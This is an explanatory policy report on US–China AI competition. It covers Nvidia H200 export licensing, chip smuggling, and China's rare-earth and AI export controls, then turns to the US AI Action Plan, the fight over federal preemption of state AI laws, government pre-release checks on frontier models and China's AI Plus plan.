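On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. Sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips to China remained banned. A January 2026 rule set upper limits of 21,000 for a chip's arithmetic score and 6,500 gigabytes a second for its memory bandwidth. The H200 is below both limits, with a score of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also had to have the chips tested in the United States and could sell China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers. Because the chips passed through the United States, the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff and avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

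In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered over two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, at about $27,000 each. But seven months after Trump's decision, few had arrived. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, telling Congress in July that exports had been "minimal".

The delay was mainly on the Chinese side. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries remained negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026),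 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 H200s, less than 5% of the orders Reuters had reported. The sales made up 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. China had provided 13% of revenue in the financial year to January 2025.

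On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and did not expect further sales there. Huang had resigned five days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is under investigation over smuggling. Chinese officials had already been refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia was giving up few sales it could count on. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), however, presents the halt as a choice to avoid more trouble in Washington. Even without China, Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter.

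### Sell the chips or withhold them

American supporters of strict controls argue that China has skilled engineers and plenty of electricity but lacks compute. In their view, every good chip that reaches China helps a Chinese developer train a better model or serve more users, and some may help the Chinese military. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling the H200 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit if they lacked chips.

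Huang argued the opposite, and Nvidia stood to earn billions if his view prevailed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and moving to another company's chips takes months of work. If Chinese developers keep using CUDA, other countries that adopt their models will probably buy American chips too. In this view, export controls give Huawei a protected market and the money to catch up.

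These positions depend on whether Nvidia's chips replace Chinese chips or add to them. Huawei has been able to sell nearly all the AI chips it makes, so in the short run H200 sales would give China extra compute without reducing Huawei's sales. Over several years, a larger market could help Huawei invest more. But the Chinese government can guarantee that market by telling companies to buy Chinese chips, whatever the United States does. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

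Lutnick's strategy was also weak because Chinese companies would accept long-term dependence only if they trusted the supply to continue, and the US government had cut off the H20 without warning three months before he spoke. Explaining the strategy on television did not help either. Selling chips might still have delayed China's switch to Huawei, since CUDA is hard to leave, but nobody can measure this because Chinese officials blocked most of the sales.

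Many members of Congress prefer withholding chips from China. Proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences, require the Commerce Department to track chips after export, and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

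Both sides assume that the United States should try to stay ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that a race could end in Chinese victory, in war or in humans losing control of AI. They also note that many advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Their argument doesn't settle which chips to sell, since selling China fewer chips might slow a race or make China more determined to win it.

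### Shortages in China

Several Chinese developers have said they lack compute. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's compute, while American companies could devote far more to research. DeepSeek acknowledged in a December 2025 paper that its V3.2 model lagged behind the best closed models in world knowledge because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it.

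These statements are somewhat credible because start-ups that want investors have little reason to advertise a weakness. But the statements can also excuse a disappointing model, and American developers were short of compute too. Research topics provide more indirect evidence. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them without full retraining.

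### Huawei's output and its limits

Huawei makes phones, telecoms equipment and AI chips. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred American companies from selling it parts without a licence, and Huawei's survival made it a symbol of Chinese resistance to American pressure. Its Ascend 910C chip, which combines two processors in one package, has almost 80% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but only two-thirds of the memory bandwidth.

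In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025. Kessler may have underestimated Huawei's factories, but his figure was also for production, while IDC's was for shipments. Huawei had stockpiled processors made in Taiwan, which it obtained through an intermediary despite US rules, and South Korean memory bought before the December 2024 controls. It could use these parts to ship more chips than it newly produced.

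Fast memory is probably the tightest limit, since Chinese factories have little experience making it. In September 2025 Huawei said it would use memory of its own design. The first version of its next chip, the Ascend 950, would have a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the H20's. A version with 4 terabytes a second would follow at the end of 2026.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and calculates about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses almost four times as much electricity. Chinese operators can tolerate this more easily than American ones because China has been adding power stations much faster. However, the design doesn't increase the supply of chips, and each system uses more than five times as many as Nvidia's.

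Software is another obstacle. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek after R1 to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but repeated technical problems forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's only to run the model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of advanced computing limited its service and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei's new systems arrived in large numbers.

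Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total AI chip output that year would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's. He expected the figure to fall to 2% by 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips faster and making more of them. He supports strict export controls, but his conclusion doesn't depend on a low estimate of Huawei's production. Huawei can fall further behind Nvidia even while supplying a growing share of China's market.

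### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have also brought banned chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Smuggling is hard to measure because customs officers can easily miss chips inside ordinary servers, and a server can change owners several times after it leaves the United States.

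Court cases give a firmer minimum. On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They described the chips as vital to national security. Trump allowed sales of the H200 the same day, in return for a share of the price.

In the most prominent case, American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The company used to be run by Alice Huang, whose ties to Jensen Huang led to scrutiny of him. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.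 Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. If so, concern for trade relations weakened enforcement of controls that officials justified on security grounds.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally avoid the chip controls by renting computing power in Malaysia or Indonesia. Export rules applied to the movement of chips, so an owner in a third country could buy Blackwell chips, keep them there, and let a Chinese developer train a model on them over the internet. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips. It gives no evidence for this broad claim, but if it is true, the developers could have rented the chips rather than smuggled them.

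On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual and suggests limited trust in the bureau. Data centres abroad must now identify users who belong to companies from China and other restricted countries. Sellers also face extra licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes into China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) notes an exception for American companies that report on their use of the chips.

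EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain data-centre access at an arithmetic score of 12 million. Each H200 scores 15,824, so about 760 of them would reach it. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined score of about 32 million. A Chinese company could still run small experiments below the threshold, but a training run like V3's would be well above it.

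The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. Direct sales of licensed chips to China had been under $10 billion a year. If Jefferies is roughly right, the data centres affected by the rule matter far more to Nvidia than its direct sales to China did. Some of these data centres also have non-Chinese customers, so the forecast doesn't measure how much compute Chinese companies rent.

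It is too early to tell how well the rule works. The Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a 90-day period. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Two days later, Trump and Xi Jinping held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen, but they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

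### China's controls on rare earths

China also restricted exports in 2025. In April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven of the 17 rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Manufacturers use small amounts of rare earths in many products, including the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and factory machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Shortages followed within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for several days in May.

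These controls gave China a way to bargain over technology. By early July the US government had lifted a recent ban on selling chip-design software to China, and two weeks later it agreed to allow H20 sales there. Lutnick's statement that the H20 was part of the magnet agreement is direct evidence of a link. Huang's lobbying may also have helped, but it had not prevented the H20 restriction in April.

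On 9 October 2025, China added five more metals to its export controls and extended the rules to foreign goods in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A factory in Germany would have needed Chinese permission to export a $1,000 component containing $1 worth of these materials. Chinese officials would also have reviewed each application that involved advanced chips or AI with possible military uses. The US government had long applied similar rules to foreign-made chips, and ten days earlier it had extended its restrictions to many more subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

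Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend these new measures for a year, but China kept its April controls in place. When the year ended in November 2026, China extended its suspension only to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024, a day after the US government announced new chip controls. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, though the ban still applies to military uses. These short extensions make it easy for China to reimpose the controls if talks go badly.

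### The draft list of 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and large computing clusters. In 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a say in any deal. The new draft covers much more of the industry.

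According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, which AsiaOne published in October, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Installing the model abroad takes the weights out of the company's control, while online access keeps them on its own servers.

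The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public in open-source releases or papers, and it provides for simpler licensing of other open-source exports. Without the exemption, officials would be trying to control files that anyone can download, and strict licensing would damage China's strategy of winning foreign users with free models. The exemption gives developers another reason to publish their weights, although the simpler procedure could still let officials review a powerful new model before its release.

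The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The timing suggests that the government also wanted bargaining power, since the draft appeared a month before Xi's meeting with Trump and while the rare-earth suspension was about to expire. ChinaTalk reported that companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even though the government has not yet issued a final list.

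## America's AI Action Plan and the fight over regulation

The US government used export controls to slow Chinese AI developers and promised to remove rules at home to help American ones move faster. Both policies appear in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and national security adviser Marco Rubio signed the plan. They argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages.

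### The order that came before the plan

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. That threshold was about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3, so the requirement affected few companies. Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American "dominance" in AI the goal and directed officials to write a plan to achieve it.

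R1 was still little known in the United States when Trump made these decisions, but Sacks soon used it to justify them. On 27 January he wrote that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He answered, "Obviously not". The legal scholar Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that China already had binding rules. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before developers release generative AI to the public.

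### What the plan asked agencies to do

The White House's plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers removing rules, encouraging open-weight models, and spreading the use of AI in business, government and the military. The second, infrastructure, covers building more data centres, chip factories and power stations. The third, diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and testing models for dangers. The results below come from *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

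| Pillar | Measure | Main agencies | Result by 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI | White House science and budget offices | Science office asked the public for comments |
| Innovation | Test Chinese models for censorship and security flaws | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Published tests of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot models |
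| Innovation | Create a market where start-ups can buy compute without long contracts | Commerce Department, science agencies | No federal market |
| Infrastructure | Speed up permits and offer federal land for data centres | Energy Department and others | Two projects on a fast track, four sites selected, none complete |
| Infrastructure | Expand the electricity grid | Energy Department, grid regulator | $1.9 billion on offer, no evidence of new capacity |
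| Diplomacy and security | Export packages of American chips, models and software | Commerce Department | 78 applications, no winners announced |
| Diplomacy and security | Make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen customers | Science funding agencies | No new enforcement found |

The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan. Agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and started work on nine. Public records did not show what had happened to the other 33. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations that only required them to publish a document, and the least on those that needed builders, Congress, companies or foreign governments to act. The center considers this significant progress, and a year is a short time to build power lines. Meanwhile, American companies were building data centres with private money, so the plan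 has probably contributed little to the construction boom so far.

Besides deregulation, the plan covers AI safety and security. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and asked DARPA, the military's research agency, to work on the problem. It wanted CAISI to check whether the most capable models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It also wanted enforceable screening of DNA orders, "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It described keeping computing power from adversaries as a matter of national security, although nine days earlier the government had promised to license sales of H20 chips to China.

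America's AI Action Plan recommends that federal agencies limit AI funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules but not interfere with "prudent" ones. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate rejected a much stronger measure against state AI laws.

### The ten-year ban that the Senate removed

Congress had passed few laws on AI, so states began writing their own. In March 2025 Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI warned the White House that a "patchwork" of rules could weaken America's lead. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea in May. He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". Sam Altman told Cruz's committee that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. Later that month the House of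 Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill.

Under the Senate's version, states that wanted more of a federal broadband subsidy would have to stop enforcing AI rules. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. Among Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul wanted to remove the ban, and John Cornyn worried about its effect on a new AI law in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

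Hawley, who had proposed banning AI research with Chinese companies, was at least as concerned about China as Cruz was. Republicans could therefore take the rivalry seriously and still want states to regulate AI.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a compromise under which the ban would last five years and spare child safety laws and a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban. Blackburn told the Senate that states had protected children and performers while Congress had failed to act. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

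The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Only hours earlier the ban had seemed likely to survive, and Cruz himself voted to remove it once the compromise collapsed. He then listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium", along with California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors. Cantwell also appealed to national leadership, saying in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress could now write a federal framework to speed it up.

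### Trump's order of December 2025

Trump tried again in November, asking Republicans to put a single federal standard into the annual defence bill and warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (TechRadar, *Trump's push to overrule AI regulation falters as Republicans split*). Sanders, Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis were among the Republicans who objected, accusing Trump of abandoning his voters for large technology companies (Fortune, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*, 2025). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

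On 8 December Trump wrote that America needed "only One Rulebook" to keep its lead, according to LexisNexis (2025). The same day, he allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 chip to China. Both decisions would be hard to justify by their effect on the race alone, because China was short of compute. American technology companies had lobbied for both. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* describes months of pressure for a national standard from OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also warned that state laws could make the United States less competitive with China.

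Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot cancel state laws this way, as DeSantis pointed out. OpenAI had conceded in March that overriding them "will require an act of Congress", according to the Washington Examiner. The order, printed as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore relies on lawsuits, money and federal rules:

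- The Justice Department forms a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists the laws it considers onerous and denies those states part of the remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies consider giving grants only to states that do not pass such laws, or promise not to enforce them.
- The communications regulator considers a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws.
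- Trump's advisers draft a law for Congress that leaves states their powers over child safety, data centres and their own use of AI.

In the order, Trump gave three objections to state laws and presented them all as obstacles to winning the AI race. The first, that start-ups have difficulty following 50 sets of rules, does concern speed. The other two don't depend on competition with China. He said that some states force "ideological bias" on models, citing a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, and that some regulate business beyond their borders.

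At the signing, Trump said that China was "unified because they have one vote", meaning Xi Jinping's, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). He also claimed that Chinese companies have a single place to go for approval, while American ones might need 50 (Colorado Sun, 2025). He told reporters that companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval". This is an argument for central regulation, since a central authority that can refuse approval is a regulator. Six months later, his administration came close to creating such an authority.

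### State laws in late 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states in charge of matters such as child protection, zoning and public services. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering laws on AI development, a much narrower scope than the 2025 ban. Even so, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

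The dispute was still open at the end of November because the warning about China had not persuaded Congress, in a year and a half, to override state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had opposed every federal attempt to do so since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the November congressional elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

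### Does removing rules make a country safer?

Abiri calls the thinking behind these policies the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race, because each month gained does more for its security than any rule could. Abiri argues that this view depends on three assumptions, and rejects all of them: that a head start turns into a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

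The evidence against a lasting American lead is strong. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the difference fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. MMLU exaggerates the change because the best models were approaching its maximum score, which left little room for a difference to show. Still, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and by July 2026 it seemed to be down to weeks.

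Abiri attributes the narrowing gap between US and Chinese developers to how easily knowledge about AI spreads. Developers publish models, researchers change jobs, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. The United States' roughly tenfold advantage over China in AI computing power did not stop Chinese developers from catching up.

Even a temporary lead can be useful. The White House wrote in its plan that the risks in American models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. If an American model can find a new kind of software flaw three months before a Chinese one can, defenders have three months to repair their systems. Each new generation of models renews this benefit as long as the United States stays ahead. Defenders benefit only if somebody tests the models and acts on the results, so this argument for developing AI quickly also requires some oversight.

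Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies try out new products under supervision, and cut the average time to authorise them by 40%. American drug regulators reduced their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. These cases show that a good procedure is faster than a bad one, but not that companies move faster with rules than without them. A developer with a lead of only a few months could also lose it during a ten-month review.

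China's experience supports both sides. Baidu waited about six months for regulators to assess its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. This contradicts Sacks's claim that China would not hold back its companies, but it also shows that a security review can delay a developer for months. Most of the leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork, so the delay depends heavily on how officials design and run the review. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, and cites American banking regulations that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

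Abiri's main security worry is that unregulated developers will make dangerous tools cheap for everyone, including a country's enemies. Labels that record where a picture came from would make faked news footage easier to detect, and screening DNA orders would make it harder to build a pathogen. Large developers voluntarily promised some measures of this kind, but Abiri found that they had introduced few of them widely. The White House also supported DNA screening and asked for it to be compulsory, but a year later the Wilson Center could find no new way of enforcing it.

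Supporters of rapid AI development reply that delay also does harm. Patients would wait longer for drugs that AI might help discover, and a rival that developed stronger AI first could use it in cyberattacks or war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that AI would soon pose grave threats to national security. He also said that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

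These are good reasons to avoid long delays, but they do not show that a rule that delays a developer by a week, such as a duty to report test results, would change who leads. Abiri's critique is convincing against the claim that almost any regulation endangers America's position, but weaker against objections to particular rules that would cause delays of months. It also can't settle the dispute over state laws, because someone who accepts all of it could still prefer one federal law to 50 different ones.

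### The government starts checking models

In 2026 the administration became more worried about what American models could do. According to the Wilson Center, people involved in the talks said Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon". A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licence requirement.

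On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Wilson Center describes this as a temporary limit on access by non-Americans, which officials imposed after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the models' safeguards. Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote in October that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the models until 1 July. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

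Less than a year after promising to remove obstacles for American developers, the government had kept two of their best models off the market for 19 days. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the government's approach had "veered" from the plan and was creating market uncertainty. The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about the access framework in early November. The events of June fit Abiri's earlier warning that unpredictable enforcement can slow companies more than clear rules do.

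The next step, also voluntary, was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

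Trump still uses the race argument. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". But officials now use the rivalry to support different policies. In 2025 they cited it as a reason to leave developers alone. Once models became much better at cyberattacks, the same fear of foreign adversaries gave officials a reason to inspect American models and restrict who could use them. The models' abilities probably mattered more to this change than any shift in the national mood.

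Anthropic also chose to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

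Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and other developers can still train their own models during the delay. Supporters of regulation can cite the estimate as evidence that a company can spend six weeks on safety without slowing AI progress much, while supporters of racing can answer that one company's restraint achieves very little unless its competitors, including those in China, also slow down.

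## China's AI Plus plan and whether China is racing for the same goal

American officials often defend their AI policies as part of a race with China. China's main AI policy of 2025, commonly called AI Plus, was however mostly about getting companies, officials and households to use AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on 26 August as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025).

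The name follows Internet Plus, a mid-2010s campaign to spread online services through older industries. China's leaders announced AI Plus at their annual economic conference in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have prompted it. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still described the plan as "more like a policy meme", because nobody had divided up the work among ministries. DeepSeek's success may have made officials more ambitious when they set the targets in August.

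### Six fields and a target that is hard to measure

The State Council chose six fields for AI Plus.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, faster moves from discovery to product |
| Industry | AI in design, production and services; smart farm machinery and drones |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots |
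| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, health assistants, help with caring for old people |
| Governance | Automated paperwork, disaster warnings, public security, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

Under the AI Plus plan, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China should become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. None of the numerical targets concerns how capable Chinese models should be.

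The State Council did not say what the percentages are a share of, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on measurement. The English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese text uses the same word, *pujilü*, for both. It also adds "and other applications" after devices and agents, which widens the target. A trade newspaper, China Electronics News (2025), gives connected cars, AI phones and smart home equipment as examples of the devices.

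How hard the 90% target is to meet depends on what officials measure. If 90% of households owned a phone with a built-in AI assistant, officials could report success even if few factories or hospitals used AI for anything important. People replace their phones every few years anyway, so that target would be fairly easy to meet. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) interprets the target as covering wide areas of the economy, which would be far harder.

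### How local governments carry it out

The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, in charge of coordination and told every region to adapt the plan to local conditions. According to Singer, such campaigns usually start with Beijing signaling what it wants. Local governments and private investors then pay for projects, many of which fail, and the successful ones spread.

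Officials wanted quick results. Three days after the release, Huo Fupeng of the NDRC called the next one to two years a "critical window", according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). Plans for single sectors followed, including those for manufacturing, energy and education, which CSET has translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) and *“AI + Education” Action Plan*. The manufacturing plan promises 1,000 model companies.

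Provinces had begun making AI plans before the August document. Liaoning, in the north-east, aimed for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, built on Shenyang's heavy industry and Dalian's technology companies. That target is for selling AI, while Beijing's campaign is about using it. Local officials have long reported the size of industries but have almost no experience reporting how well hospitals use software.

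Free Chinese models make all this cheaper, because a province can adapt DeepSeek's or Alibaba's model instead of training its own. Singer still expected the plan to fall short. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and local governments were deep in debt. He also argued that AI is harder to spread than the internet services of the 2010s. The technology for mobile payments and food delivery already worked, so companies needed money mainly to find users. A hospital may need years to fit an AI system to its records, its routines and the law.

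The shortage of money has eased since Singer wrote. Several AI companies raised large sums on the stock market in the winter of 2025–26, and bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. His point about hospitals still stands, because more money for developers doesn't make hospital records better organized.

The AI Plus plan could also lead to waste. Singer warns in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* of "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that it exhausts everyone involved. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Fu (2025) found similar concerns among academics, scientists and commentators in China, who complained of uncoordinated projects and of technology that might not bring the growth officials expect.

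### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030 and continues AI Plus. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both can be true, because planners can include AI in every chapter as a tool for industry without promising a dramatic breakthrough.

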